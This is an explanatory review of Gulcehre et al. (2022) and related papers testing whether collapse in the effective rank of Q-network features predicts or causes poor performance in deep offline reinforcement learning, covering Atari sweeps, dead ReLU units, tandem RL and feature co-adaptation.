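# Gulcehre et al. (2022) on implicit regularization in deep offline reinforcement learning: does effective rank predict performance?

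## Effective rank and the earlier claim that its collapse harms learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. The agent usually learns by acting and observing the results, but in offline RL it learns only from a fixed dataset of logged experience. This is useful where trial and error is expensive or dangerous, as in medicine or robotics. However, if the agent misjudges an action, it cannot try the action to correct its estimate. Agents built on deep neural networks often perform poorly when they learn this way, and sometimes get worse the longer they train.

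One possible explanation for poor performance is that the network's internal description of its inputs can shrink to a small number of dimensions during training. Researchers measure this shrinkage with effective rank. Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) tested this explanation in *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. They found that rank and performance are associated only in restricted settings, and that the association disappeared when they varied the training settings more widely. Developers can compute effective rank from the dataset alone, so they could have used a reliable link to choose among trained agents without letting any of them act.

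### Q-networks and their features

Most of these agents use a Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward of taking an action in a state. In an Atari game, the state is a few recent screen images and the actions are joystick moves. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, typically 0.99, so later rewards count for less.

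The dataset consists of single steps: a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. No single step contains the total future reward, so the training method builds a target from the reward it has and an estimate of the rest. For Q-learning the loss to minimize is

L = Σ ( r + γ max Q̄(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )²

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′. Q̄ is the target network, a delayed copy of the Q-network that holds the targets still for a while. The difference inside the outer brackets is the temporal-difference (TD) error. Training an estimate towards a target that contains the network's own earlier estimates is called bootstrapping, and TD learning is the family of methods that work this way. The deep Q-learning algorithm, DQN, belongs to it. Offline DQN, the same algorithm run on a fixed dataset, is the main agent in the DeepMind study.

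The last hidden layer of the network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its features (512 of them in the standard Atari network). The output layer computes only weighted sums of these features. The feature matrix Φ stacks the features for a batch of inputs, one row per input. If the rows of Φ all lie close to a few common directions, the output layer can use only those few directions. Two states that should have very different values may then have nearly identical features, and the network will assign them nearly identical values.

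### How effective rank works

The ordinary rank of a matrix is its number of non-zero singular values, which measure how far the matrix extends along each of its independent directions. In a trained network hardly any singular value is exactly zero, so ordinary rank reveals little. Effective rank leaves out the directions that contribute almost nothing. With the singular values sorted from largest to smallest, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σₙ, it is

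effective rank = the smallest k for which (σ₁ + … + σₖ) / (σ₁ + … + σₙ) ≥ 1 − δ

The threshold δ is 0.01, so effective rank is the number of singular values needed to reach 99% of the total.

A feature matrix with singular values of 90, 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.5 has an effective rank of 4 when δ = 0.01. The values add up to 100, and their running sums are 90, 95, 98, 99.5 and 100, so the fourth sum is the first to reach 99% of the total. With δ = 0.05, the same matrix would have an effective rank of 2. Doubling every feature doubles every singular value but doesn't change their ratios, so the effective rank stays the same. For 512 features and δ = 0.01, the highest possible effective rank is 507, which occurs when all the singular values are equal.

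Gulcehre and colleagues give the code for this calculation in an appendix. It counts the running sums that are at least 99% of the total, subtracts that count from the number of singular values D, and adds 1. In the example, two of the five running sums meet the threshold, giving 5 − 2 + 1 = 4. A ReLU unit passes on positive inputs and outputs zero otherwise, and it is dead if it outputs zero for every input. If the last hidden layer consists entirely of dead ReLU units, every singular value is zero, and so are the running sums and the total. The formula would then require a division by zero, but the code returns D − D + 1 = 1, because zero is at least 99% of zero and all D running sums therefore count. An effective rank of 1 can therefore mean that the layer has one dominant direction or that it transmits nothing, in which case the agent's estimates are the same in every state.

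### The observed collapse

The DeepMind study examines a claim from *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, October 2020; ICLR 2021), which reported a steep fall in effective rank during TD learning. The paper calls this "under-parameterization" because a large network ends up behaving like a small one. It is implicit because the loss contains no penalty on rank. Regularization is likewise called implicit when the architecture or training method itself favors some solutions over others.

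In the main offline experiments, they trained DQN on a random 5% of the data logged from earlier Atari agents and measured effective rank on batches of 2,048 transitions. After an initial period of learning, the rank dropped, often to between 20 and 100 out of 512. Return, the total reward an agent collects in an episode, generally fell too, and the rank tended to start dropping near the point where return peaked.

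Kumar and colleagues tested several other explanations for the falling rank. Rank still fell with four times as much data, and with CQL, an offline algorithm designed to handle the mismatch between the actions an agent chooses and those in its dataset. In a gridworld, a small maze of 256 cells, rank collapsed even when they restarted the network from scratch at each round of fitting. Rank also fell when the network only had to evaluate a fixed policy.

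The most informative control removed bootstrapping. The network learned to predict the Monte Carlo return, the discounted sum of the rewards that followed in the logs, instead of a target built from its own estimates. Effective rank rose and then stabilized on five Atari games with both dataset sizes. This is good evidence that bootstrapping contributed to the collapse in these experiments. It does not directly test whether collapse lowers return, because the task was to predict the value of a given policy rather than to find a better one.

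The closest evidence that rank collapse harms learning comes from the gridworld, where the correct values can be computed exactly. Kumar and his co-authors measured how well a linear function of the learned features could reproduce those values, and found that the error rose as the rank collapsed. In a variant where each state had its own distinct input code, rank fell by only about five, the error went down, and the agent learned good policies. On the Atari game Seaquest, where the correct values are unknown, the TD error rose as rank fell.

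That mechanism is plausible, because the output layer cannot represent the required values if the features span too few directions. But much of the evidence consists of curves over training time, and any two quantities that deteriorate during training will be correlated whether or not one affects the other.

The online results were also mixed. On Atari, more gradient updates per step of new experience led to lower rank and lower scores. Among the simulated robot tasks, the more complex Ant task showed the same pattern, but in HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, more updates raised the rank instead of collapsing it, and performance was good. Rank and performance still moved together in these three tasks.

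### Two theories of why rank falls

To explain the collapse, Kumar and colleagues analyzed two simplified stand-ins for a Q-network. Both analyses assume a fixed dataset and a fixed policy.

In the kernel regression model, the network predicts the value of an input from the values of similar inputs in the data. Each round of bootstrapping applies the same smoothing matrix A to the targets:

Qₖ₊₁ = A(R + γPQₖ)

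Here R holds the rewards and P the probabilities of moving from one state and action to the next. Starting from Q₀ = 0 and applying the rule repeatedly gives

Qₖ = A(I + S + S² + … + Sᵏ⁻¹)R, with S = γPA

The effective rank of the sum in brackets tends to fall as k grows. For example, suppose S multiplies one direction by 0.9 and another by 0.5. After one round, the sum has size 1 in both directions. After two rounds the sizes are 1.9 and 1.5, and after many they approach 10 and 2. The effective rank falls because the weaker direction shrinks relative to the stronger one.

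The proof requires S to be a "normal" matrix, one whose singular values equal the absolute values of its eigenvalues. It guarantees that the rank falls at every round only if S is also positive semi-definite; otherwise the rank may rise between some rounds. The model is also limited in what it can explain. The ratio in the example settles at one fifth, which is a decline but not necessarily a collapse, and the model's matrix maps rewards to values, whereas the experiments measured the feature matrix.

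The deep linear model has layers and features but no nonlinear units. The argument requires at least three layers, gradient descent in infinitely small steps, and "balanced" weights, meaning that neighboring layers other than the last share their singular values. Under these assumptions, large singular values of the feature weights grow faster than small ones, so effective rank falls within a single round of fitting. Supervised learning has the same tendency, but bootstrapping makes the drops in rank accumulate from round to round.

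Kumar and his co-authors argue for that accumulation by treating the result of each round as the best compromise between fitting the targets and keeping effective rank low. They chose this form as a simplification because they did not know the exact implicit penalty. They first consider the case where there are no rewards and the targets are the network's previous outputs. Keeping the old weights would fit these targets perfectly at the old rank, so any better compromise must involve some error in exchange for a lower rank. This lower-rank network then produces the targets for the next round, and the process repeats from the lower rank.

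Real rewards and transitions can make the targets more complex than the previous outputs, which puts some rank back. The resulting bound is

rank after k rounds ≤ initial rank + Σ cⱼ − Σ ‖Qⱼ − yⱼ‖ / λⱼ

where both sums run over the rounds so far. The term cⱼ limits how much rank the rewards and transitions add in round j, ‖Qⱼ − yⱼ‖ is the fitting error left at the end of the round, and λⱼ is the strength of the preference for low rank. Rank must fall if the errors outweigh the additions. The authors proved that cⱼ is zero when the targets are already very close to the previous estimates, as happens near convergence. In general, they wrote, their assumptions do not determine it. The theory thus identifies a way in which bootstrapping can drive rank down, without establishing that it will do so throughout the training of a real network. Neither model represents individual ReLU units, so neither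 covers the loss of rank that occurs when units die.

### A penalty against collapse

If low rank does harm, raising it should help. Kumar and colleagues could not optimize effective rank directly, because it is a whole number that changes in jumps. They added a substitute to the TD loss, with a weight of 0.001:

penalty = σ²max − σ²min

This is the square of the largest singular value of the feature matrix minus the square of the smallest. Reducing it pulls the singular values closer together.

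In the 5% offline setting, the penalty improved DQN on all 16 Atari games tested, with a median gain of 74.5%. It improved CQL, the stronger offline algorithm, on 11 of the 16, with a median gain of 14.1%. Online, with frequent updates, Rainbow (an extended version of DQN) gained a median of 20.6%, but DQN lost 11.5%.

The offline DQN result is striking, though DQN is a weak baseline on small fixed datasets and the authors tuned the penalty on five of the 16 games. More fundamentally, the penalty changes more than rank. Halving every feature cuts the penalty to a quarter but leaves effective rank unchanged. The penalty therefore also rewards small features, which might stabilize training for reasons unrelated to rank. An improvement under this penalty is consistent with harm from low rank, but it can't be separated from the effect of smaller features.

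Kumar and colleagues did not claim that rank collapse is the only problem in deep Q-learning. They also wrote that the penalty "only addresses a symptom" and leaves the root cause in place. In their abstract, they wrote that rank loss "typically" corresponds to a drop in performance, but they omitted this qualifier on their project page.

### Low rank can also help

In supervised learning, where a network learns from correct answers, low rank is often a good sign. *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* (Huh et al., 2021) found that deeper networks tend to have features of lower effective rank, both at initialization and after training. The paper defines effective rank using the entropy of the singular values, so its numbers are not comparable with the 99% count.

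To separate this tendency from the greater power of deep networks, they replaced single linear layers in an image classifier with chains of linear layers. A chain can compute only what a single layer can, but it strengthens the tendency towards low rank. With a fourfold expansion throughout, accuracy rose from 86.9% to 89.0% on the CIFAR-10 image set and from 57.0% to 63.5% on CIFAR-100. On the larger ImageNet, the gain shrank from 1.8 percentage points for an 8-layer network to 0.4 for an 18-layer one, and the change reduced accuracy in networks of 34 or more layers.

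Huh and colleagues attribute the benefit to the nature of the task. Classifying natural images requires far fewer dimensions than the images contain, so a network that discards the rest generalizes better. The same bias should hurt when the true relationship is high-rank. One of their comparisons is also evidence against rank itself being the cause. An explicit penalty on effective rank left CIFAR-10 accuracy unchanged and raised CIFAR-100 accuracy by only 0.2 points, so it did not reproduce the benefit of the chains of layers.

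These findings are consistent with the ones from RL. Kumar and colleagues acknowledged that some loss of rank usually helps in supervised learning, but argued that bootstrapping reduces rank too much. A later paper from the group, *DR3*, develops this contrast. In their gridworld, supervised training on the correct values ended at a much higher rank than Q-learning did, which suggests that Q-learning had discarded directions the task needed. But no particular effective rank is bad in itself, since a rank of 50 may be enough for one game and too low for another.

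### From an association to a causal hypothesis

Gulcehre and colleagues call the idea that rank collapse causes poor performance the "rank collapse hypothesis". They grant that the earlier authors "do not concretely propose a causal link". That is fair, since the 2020 paper hedges its wording, although its title uses the verb "inhibits" and its remedy works by raising rank, both of which suggest causation. Aviral Kumar and Rishabh Agarwal, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, gave feedback on a draft of the 2022 paper.

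To make the idea testable, Gulcehre and colleagues set out a causal model of the factors that might influence rank, performance or both. For example, a high learning rate could kill ReLU units, which would lower the rank, and could separately make the value estimates unstable, which would lower the return. Rank and return would then fall together across training runs even if rank had no effect of its own. If the rank collapse hypothesis is right, however, the association should persist when many such settings vary at once, and restoring rank without changing the rest of training should restore performance.

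## Evidence from comparing many training runs

*An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* compares many agents trained with different settings on three benchmarks to see whether those with higher effective rank also earn higher returns. This evidence is observational because the researchers choose the settings but don't directly set the rank, which results from training.

### The three benchmarks

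The simplest data come from bsuite, a collection of small diagnostic tasks. For *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021) logged DQN agents as they learned to balance a pole on a cart, catch a falling object and drive a car up a hill. They made several versions of each task by replacing up to half of the agent's actions with random ones, and kept only 10% of the records. The datasets for the catching task contain about 1,800 steps each. Experiments this small take little compute, so researchers can run analyses that would take too long on Atari.

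Most of the evidence comes from Atari. Gulcehre, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *RL Unplugged*, released data for 46 games, using five DQN training runs of 50 million transitions for each game. The data therefore include play from every stage of learning, from nearly random to skilled. To compare games with different scoring systems, they used a normalized score:

normalized score = (agent's score − random agent's score) / (best online DQN score − random agent's score)

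A random agent scores 0, and the best version of the DQN agent that generated the data scores 1.

The third benchmark is SeekAvoid, a level of the 3D environment DeepMind Lab in which the agent must collect some objects and avoid others. The agent sees only what is in front of it, so it needs some memory of what it has seen. The data come from a well-trained agent, with random actions mixed in to cover more situations.

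### Narrow and broad sweeps

A sweep is a set of training runs that differ in chosen settings, called hyperparameters. Two of them matter most here. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the network's weights, and the batch size is the number of transitions used for one update. The main Atari sweeps all used offline DQN:

| Sweep | Batch size | Updates per run | Settings varied |
|---|---|---|---|
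| Default | 256 | 2 million | 4 learning rates, from 0.00003 to 0.0005 |
| Small batch | 32 | 100 million | 3 learning rates, from 0.00003 to 0.0003 |
| Long | 256 | 20 million | 12 learning rates, from 0.00001 to 0.01 |
| Long, with many changes | 256 | 20 million | 128 combinations of activation function, dataset size, learning rate and other settings |

These runs differ greatly in how often they reuse the data. Each game's dataset has 250 million transitions, and the default runs make the equivalent of about two passes through it, the small-batch runs about 13, and the long runs about 20. Since collapse tends to come late in training, a short sweep may end before it happens.

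The central result comes from comparing a narrow selection of runs with a broad one. The narrow selection contains a single algorithm with a batch size of 32 and a few learning rates close to those in the original benchmark. Near the end of training, agents in this selection with higher effective rank tended to have higher returns, as the rank collapse hypothesis predicts. In the broad selection, which adds other models and a wider range of hyperparameters, this relationship disappeared and almost reversed.

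The broad result shows that effective rank is a poor measure for comparing different kinds of agents. A developer who picked the network with the highest effective rank from the broad selection would have no good reason to expect a high return. The result does not rule out an effect of rank on performance, because a change in architecture could raise the rank while harming the agent in some other way, which would hide the benefit of a higher rank.

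In the long sweep, rank and return were strongly correlated in networks with ReLU units, even though the highest learning rate was a thousand times the lowest. The type of network seems to matter more than the range of learning rates, since the researchers found no such correlation in networks with tanh units, which squash their input smoothly into the range from −1 to 1.

Rank also did not correlate strongly with return on SeekAvoid, either within each of three agent variants or across all three together. The researchers trained R2D2, a form of Q-learning with a memory, in its plain form and with each of two modifications, CURL and SAM. CURL adds a task in which the network must recognize altered versions of the same image, and SAM steers training towards solutions that small changes to the weights do not disrupt. SeekAvoid is only one DeepMind Lab level, but the result makes it harder to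 treat the Atari pattern as a general property of Q-learning.

### Sorting runs by their rank

For two Atari games, the researchers also put a number on the difference between high-rank and low-rank agents. They chose Asterix, where rewards are frequent, and Gravitar, where they are rare and hard to find. The runs varied in activation function, learning rate, dataset, how often the target network was refreshed, and the use of CURL or SAM. The calculation splits the runs at a threshold of effective rank, such as the median, and takes

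difference = mean score of runs above the threshold − mean score of runs below it

ReLU networks with above-median rank had normalized scores 0.089 higher on Asterix and 1.146 higher on Gravitar than those with below-median rank. The Gravitar difference is larger than the gap between a random agent and the best online DQN. However, normalization divides by that gap, so a modest difference in game points can become a large normalized difference in a game where the online DQN barely beat random play. This makes the sizes of the two effects hard to compare, although both favor higher rank.

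The results for tanh networks were mixed and mostly not statistically significant. The row for tanh on Asterix is also unreliable because its printed signs and p-values are inconsistent with each other.

Gulcehre et al. call this difference an "average treatment effect", a term from randomized trials. In a drug trial, researchers choose at random who receives the drug, so the treated and untreated groups are alike in other respects. Here, each network's rank emerged from training, along with its return, instead of being assigned, and the researchers sorted the runs by rank after they finished.

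Suppose ten runs with a suitable learning rate end with a rank of 200 and a score of 0.8, while ten runs with an excessive learning rate end with a rank of 5 and a score of 0.1. Splitting the runs at the median rank gives a difference of 0.7 in average score, even if the learning rate caused both the rank and the score. A small p-value would not rule this out, because it is evidence only against chance as the explanation. The researchers concede that other hyperparameters can influence performance and that their estimate does not necessarily measure a causal effect. The ReLU figures are best read as another description of the correlation.

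Gulcehre et al. also checked for Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within separate groups disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. They divided the runs into equal-sized subgroups by hyperparameter and model variant, and found no consistent trend that pooling had hidden. This makes pooling a less likely explanation for the mixed results, but a shared cause is still a problem because learning rate can affect both rank and return within every subgroup.

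### Three phases of training

The relationship between rank and return also changes during training. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* distinguishes three phases in the offline DQN runs with ReLU units.

In the first phase, effective rank falls abruptly, sometimes to a single digit within a few updates, and then starts to recover slowly. The agent learns simple behavior that earns little reward. The researchers attribute this phase to gradient descent's known tendency to fit simple functions before complex ones. While the network's output still depends on little of the variation in its inputs, a few directions are enough to represent them. This early collapse does not reduce performance, and return can even improve as rank falls.

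In the second phase, the rank rises and usually levels off. The agent picks up more complex behavior and reaches its best returns.

In the third phase, the rank collapses again, often to 1, and return usually falls with it. The researchers call this underfitting, because the network has lost some of its capacity to fit the targets. They found no evidence of overfitting, the memorization of data that one might expect after long training in supervised learning. They suspect that the target network causes the underfitting by assigning inflated values to actions that the dataset does not contain. The third phase does not occur in every setting, and in some runs the rank collapses without a matching fall in return.

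On MsPacman, the agent passed quickly through the first phase, improved during the second, and lost both rank and performance in the third. On IceHockey, it never left the first phase, and its rank and return stayed low throughout. The online agent that produced the IceHockey data played poorly, so most of the data contains little more than random exploration. Because the offline agent never performed well, collapse cannot explain its low return.

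The phases also explain how the final rank depends on the learning rate. After one million updates, rank plotted against learning rate is roughly bell-shaped. Ranks are low at both ends because agents with very small learning rates are still in the first phase, while those with very large ones have already reached the third. By 20 million updates, more of the agents with larger learning rates have collapsed, so the peak has moved towards smaller learning rates. The peak is also lower in most games.

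A low rank at the end of training can therefore mean either that an agent needs more training or a larger learning rate, or that it has trained too long or with too large a learning rate. Both kinds of agent perform badly, which probably explains much of the strong correlation in the long ReLU sweep. Learning rates in that sweep span a factor of a thousand, so it includes many of these failures. A measure can separate them from successful agents without being able to order the successful ones by performance.

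*Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of how networks lose their ability to learn, similarly describes the study as showing a less straightforward link between rank and performance than researchers had assumed. But it treats a collapse in rank to a very small value as a reliable sign that an agent is underfitting at the end of training. This summary is fair for the ReLU agents if "underfitting" includes agents that never learned much as well as those that deteriorated. It gives no reason to expect an agent with a rank of 300 to outperform one with a rank of 150.

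### Dataset size and value error

The amount of data strongly affects which phases an agent reaches. The researchers trained agents on random samples of the Atari data, from 5% of the transitions to the full dataset. With 5%, both rank and return collapsed severely, and the agents never moved from the first phase to the second. With larger samples, the collapse was milder and the agents performed considerably better.

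The main offline experiments of Kumar and colleagues used 5% samples of the dataset, where collapse is worst. The association in their plots may therefore not be as strong for agents trained on the full dataset.

A smaller sample contains less varied data, and it also makes the agent train on each transition far more often. At a batch size of 256, a million updates amount to about one pass through the full dataset but about 20 passes through a 5% sample. Both the reduced variety and the repetition could lower the agent's rank and its return.

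Among agents trained on different amounts of data, those with higher rank did not always earn higher returns. Agents trained on half of the data sometimes had a higher rank than agents trained on all of it but performed worse. On the game Zaxxon, the agent trained on the full dataset performed worse than the agent trained on half of it, even though its rank was at least as high. These are individual comparisons, but they show that rank and return, which loosely agree when agents trained on 5% of the data are compared with agents trained on all of it, do not always agree when the amounts of data are closer.

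The study also reports a link between effective rank and value error, the gap between the future reward a network predicts and the discounted reward the agent then collects. The accompanying text refers to performance, but the plot shows value error, and the two can differ. An error harms the agent's choices only when it changes which action has the highest predicted value. If a network overestimates every action in a state by 10 points, its predictions are badly wrong, but the agent still picks the same action.

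Lack of data is again a possible common cause. When an agent has seen few actions in a state, the maximum in the Q-learning target is more likely to select an unfamiliar action whose value the network overestimates. Bootstrapping then spreads the error to other states. In *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, Gulcehre and colleagues measured overestimation by letting trained agents play 100 episodes and averaging the squared amount by which predictions exceeded the reward that followed. For double DQN, a variant of DQN designed to reduce overestimation, the error became severe as the dataset shrank. Smaller datasets thus produce both larger value errors and lower ranks, so a correlation between the two does not prove that low rank causes the errors.

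### Choosing an agent by its rank

Even if effective rank does not affect performance, it could be useful for offline policy selection, which means choosing among trained policies without running any of them. Existing methods usually estimate each policy's return from logged data. In *Active Offline Policy Selection*, Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues (2021) considered these estimates too imprecise to rely on for deployment, particularly when a policy behaves very differently from the one that collected the data, and proposed supplementing them with a limited number of real trials.

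Gulcehre and his co-authors tested two simpler rules on the long sweep with 12 learning rates. One rule picks the learning rate with the highest effective rank, and the other picks the one with the fewest dead units. This test favors rank because it uses the setting where they had already found a strong correlation between rank and return.

They scored each rule by its simple regret, which Konyushkova and colleagues define as

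regret = value of the best policy − value of the chosen policy

A regret of 0 means that the rule found the best policy, so lower is better. The 2022 study mistakenly reverses this scale, stating that 1 means choosing the best policy and 0 the worst. Its discussion still fits the original definition, since it describes the lower figure as the good result.

| Selection rule | Mean regret after 2 million updates | Mean regret after 20 million updates |
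|---|---|---|
| Highest effective rank | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Fewest dead units | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Selecting agents for high rank worked better than selecting them for few dead units after 2 million updates, but worse after 20 million. The dead-unit rule probably did poorly early on because small learning rates kill few units, so the rule can favor an agent that has barely begun to learn. With ten times as much training, these slow agents have had time to improve. Selecting by rank avoids the early mistake because agents in the first phase also have low rank.

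Neither rule is reliable enough to replace testing. A developer would have to know in advance which one suits the length of training, and even the better rule fell short of the best choice by about a quarter of the available scale on average. Both rules were also applied only to agents that differed in learning rate alone. Choosing among different architectures would be harder, since the broad sweep showed no useful relationship between rank and return across them.

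Researchers have since looked for measures with a firmer theoretical basis. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes a pipeline that needs no interaction, even for tuning, as a largely under-explored problem. It proposes posterior information loss, which tracks how much uncertainty about the environment remains after learning from the data. Unlike effective rank, this quantity is proven to bound the resulting agent's regret, under the assumptions of a Bayesian model of the environment.

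## Evidence from changing one part of the training

When two training runs differ in several settings, any of those settings could explain a difference in return. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing one setting and keeping the rest fixed. Such a test can show that the setting affects the rank, but it is less informative about whether the rank affects the return, because a setting that changes the rank usually alters learning in other ways too.

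### Settings that raise or lower the rank

*An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* lists the effects of seven individual changes on the effective rank at the end of training. They include these three:

| Change | Effect on final effective rank |
|---|---|
| Replace ReLU units with tanh units | +66.97 |
| Lower the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00003 | −54.15 |
| Add CURL with a weight of 0.001 | +8.09 ± 8.27 |

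The first two effects are large. The CURL effect is smaller than its margin of error, so it is indistinguishable from zero. All seven figures measure effects on rank, not return, so they show what changes rank but do not test the rank collapse hypothesis.

The relationship between learning rate and rank is bell-shaped, which could explain why the tenfold cut lowered rank even though high learning rates also destroy it in long training. This holds if the cut left agents below the peak, at rates where they had barely begun to learn. The peak moves towards smaller rates as training continues, so the same cut could raise the final rank in a longer run.

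The activation function also affects rank in an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from one step to the next and normally uses tanh. When Gulcehre and colleagues replaced the tanh with ReLU, the rank collapsed. ReLU therefore probably contributes to the collapse, rather than just being a feature that the collapsing Atari networks shared.

### How dead units limit the rank

ReLU networks are vulnerable because their units can die. Each unit receives a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant called the bias. A high learning rate makes each update larger, and one large update can push the weights or the bias so far that the sum is negative for every input. The unit's output and gradient are then always zero, so training no longer changes its weights. It can recover only if earlier layers change enough to make the sum positive again.

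In the feature matrix, a dead unit in the last hidden layer is a column of zeros, which adds nothing to the rank. This gives a ceiling:

effective rank ≤ number of units − number of dead units

The effective rank can't exceed the number of live units, so if 480 of the 512 units are dead, it can be at most 32. The one exception is a layer with no live units, for which the code returns 1. A tanh unit does not die in this way, because its gradient never reaches exactly zero, though its output can get stuck close to −1 or 1, where the gradient is tiny.

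The number of live units in a layer limits its rank, but having many live units doesn't guarantee a high rank. A layer with 512 live units can still have a rank of 1 if all their outputs rise and fall in proportion. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes the strong correlation between dead units and rank in offline RL, but describes the exact causal relationship as unclear. A layer with very few live units must have a low rank, but if the rank falls to 20 while 400 units are still alive, dead units can't be the whole explanation.

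Dead units are another possible reason why rank and return fall together. They pass no gradient back to earlier layers, so when most units in the last hidden layer die, the layers before it receive much less training signal. The agent may then perform badly because most of the network has stopped learning, and low rank would be only one sign of this.

### High rank with poor performance

CURL tests more directly whether a high rank is enough for good performance. Its weight sets how much the image-recognition task counts relative to the TD loss. When this weight was large, the rank stayed high but the return fell.

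A likely reason is that recognizing an altered image requires features that distinguish it from other images, whether or not the differences matter for reward. For example, the position of a background cloud may help identify a frame without affecting the value of any action. Encoding such details raises the rank but does not help the agent choose actions, and the CURL task competes with value learning for the same features. Preventing rank collapse is therefore not enough for a high return. The test does not show that low rank is harmless, because this competition could outweigh any benefit from the higher rank.

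In another counterexample, offline DQN had a lower rank than behavior cloning (BC), which imitates the actions in the dataset, but earned higher returns. The two algorithms differ in more than rank, however. The Atari data include a lot of unskilled play, which BC copies along with the skilled play, while DQN can use the rewards to tell good actions from bad ones. Predicting which action a player took may also require more directions than estimating values.

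DQN, the lower-rank agent, also coped better than BC with distorted images. The researchers shifted or rescaled the game screens and summarized each agent's performance by the area under a curve, where a larger area is better. DQN averaged 2.04 on shifted images and 1.60 on rescaled images, compared with 1.26 and 0.87 for BC. Part of the gap may reflect DQN's better play on normal images, but these results do not support the idea that the higher-rank agent has more robust features.

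### Collapse without bootstrapping

Kumar and colleagues attributed rank collapse to an interaction between bootstrapping and gradient descent, and their control experiment with Monte Carlo returns supported this. But Gulcehre and colleagues found that networks trained with behavior cloning, which involves no bootstrapping, also collapse if the learning rate is high enough. TD learning, which does bootstrap, collapses at lower learning rates. Bootstrapping therefore makes collapse easier to trigger but isn't necessary for it.

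This finding seems to conflict with the paper's earlier statement that the third phase of training, the late collapse, occurs only with offline TD learning. Both could be true if the statement refers only to ordinary learning rates, or if BC networks at high learning rates collapse early, without first going through a productive middle phase.

### Two agents learning from the same data

Separate experiments test whether bootstrapping explains the poor returns themselves. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents in a setup they call tandem RL. The active agent plays the game and learns from its own experience. The passive agent learns from the same batches in the same order, but its choices never influence the data. Both are double DQN agents with the same architecture but different random starting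 weights.

The passive agent generally failed to learn well from data that were enough for its partner. Across 57 Atari games, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average after 100 million steps. Extra updates made the passive agent worse, so too little training does not explain the failure.

Ostrovski and colleagues isolated the effect of bootstrapping by giving the passive agent the active agent's targets, so that both networks trained towards the same numbers. The passive agent no longer overestimated values relative to the active one, but its return improved only slightly. They concluded that bootstrapping plays an "amplifying, rather than causal role".

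Training the passive network to reproduce the active network's estimates for every action helped much more. The gap in return shrank greatly and closed in some games. The usual targets cover only the action that the active agent took in each state, so this result suggests that much of the difficulty lies in estimating the values of actions that the data rarely or never contain.

In the forked version, an agent first trains normally and then splits into two copies. The active copy stops learning but keeps generating data, and the passive copy trains on that data. The passive copy starts out playing well and trains on data from its own initial policy, but its return fell rapidly in all but the easiest games.

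The return also collapsed when the passive copy learned with SARSA, which builds its targets from the next action in the data instead of the action with the highest estimate, and even when it learned with Monte Carlo targets, which involve no bootstrapping. The Monte Carlo network predicted the logged returns accurately, but its estimates were wrong for actions that were rare in the data. Suppose the network correctly estimates the usual action at 10 but estimates a rare action at 12 when it is worth 3. The average error on the data will be small because the rare action hardly appears there, but the agent will choose the rare action.

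Gulcehre and colleagues measured effective rank in these experiments. In the ordinary tandem setup, the passive agent ended with a lower rank than the active one. Both agents trained on identical data, so the content of the data alone cannot explain the difference in rank. The passive agent also performed worse, which is consistent with the rank collapse hypothesis.

In the forked experiments, the researchers trained the passive copy with Monte Carlo targets and with behavior value estimation (BVE), which, like SARSA, bootstraps from the recorded next action. Both methods raised the rank, but the return still fell. The rank did not collapse in these runs, so rank collapse cannot have caused the fall. Rank collapse could still do harm in other settings, but an offline agent can also fail for another reason, and restoring the rank may not fix that problem.

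Other results from tandem RL suggest that the features matter in some way. When the passive agent used the active agent's hidden layers and trained only its own output layer, it performed as well as the active agent. Either the active agent had learned better features or the passive agent, with only one layer to train, had less opportunity to go wrong. On simple control tasks, the performance gap between the agents shrank with wider networks and grew with deeper ones. Ostrovski and colleagues speculated that the effect of depth is related to the low-rank bias of deep networks. The passive agent improved substantially when 10–20% of its training data came from its own play, and the gap disappeared at 50%.

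### From low rank to similar features

Aviral Kumar and Rishabh Agarwal, two of the main researchers behind the original claim, had already changed their explanation by the time the DeepMind study appeared. In *DR3* (December 2021), they and four co-authors shifted the focus from rank to what they call feature co-adaptation. This means that the dot product φ(s, a)·φ(s′, a′) between the feature vectors of two consecutive state-action pairs, one on each side of the TD update, becomes very large. This can happen because the vectors point in similar directions or because they are long.

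To see why this could be harmful, consider one transition and a network whose features stay fixed while the output weights change. An update with learning rate α moves Q(s, a) towards its target. If the features of the next pair overlap with those of the current one, the update moves the target as well. The TD error changes as follows:

new error = old error × [1 − α(‖φ(s, a)‖² − γ φ(s, a)·φ(s′, a′))]

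If ‖φ(s, a)‖² is 1, the dot product is 1.2 and γ is 0.99, the factor is 1 + 0.188α. The error grows with every update, however small the learning rate, because the target moves further than the estimate. A target network delays this feedback without removing it. In supervised learning the target does not move, so the factor is 1 − α‖φ(s, a)‖², and the error grows only if the learning rate is too high. The DR3 team proved a version of this condition for a whole dataset, showing that linear TD learning does not converge if the sum of the dot products is at least 1/γ times the sum of the features' squared lengths.

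They then compared four ways of training a Q-network on 1% of the data from two Atari games:

| Method | Next-step value in the target | Dot products |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo regression | None; uses logged rewards only | Low and stable |
| Offline SARSA | Value of the recorded next action | Low and stable |
| TD learning | Average value under the policy that collected the data | Keep rising |
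| Q-learning | Highest estimated value | Keep rising |

The comparison between offline SARSA and TD learning is the most informative. Both use bootstrapping to estimate the value of the same policy, but only TD learning can use the values of actions that the policy might have taken and that do not appear in the dataset. The researchers therefore concluded that co-adaptation arises when bootstrapping relies on actions absent from the data, and not from bootstrapping alone.

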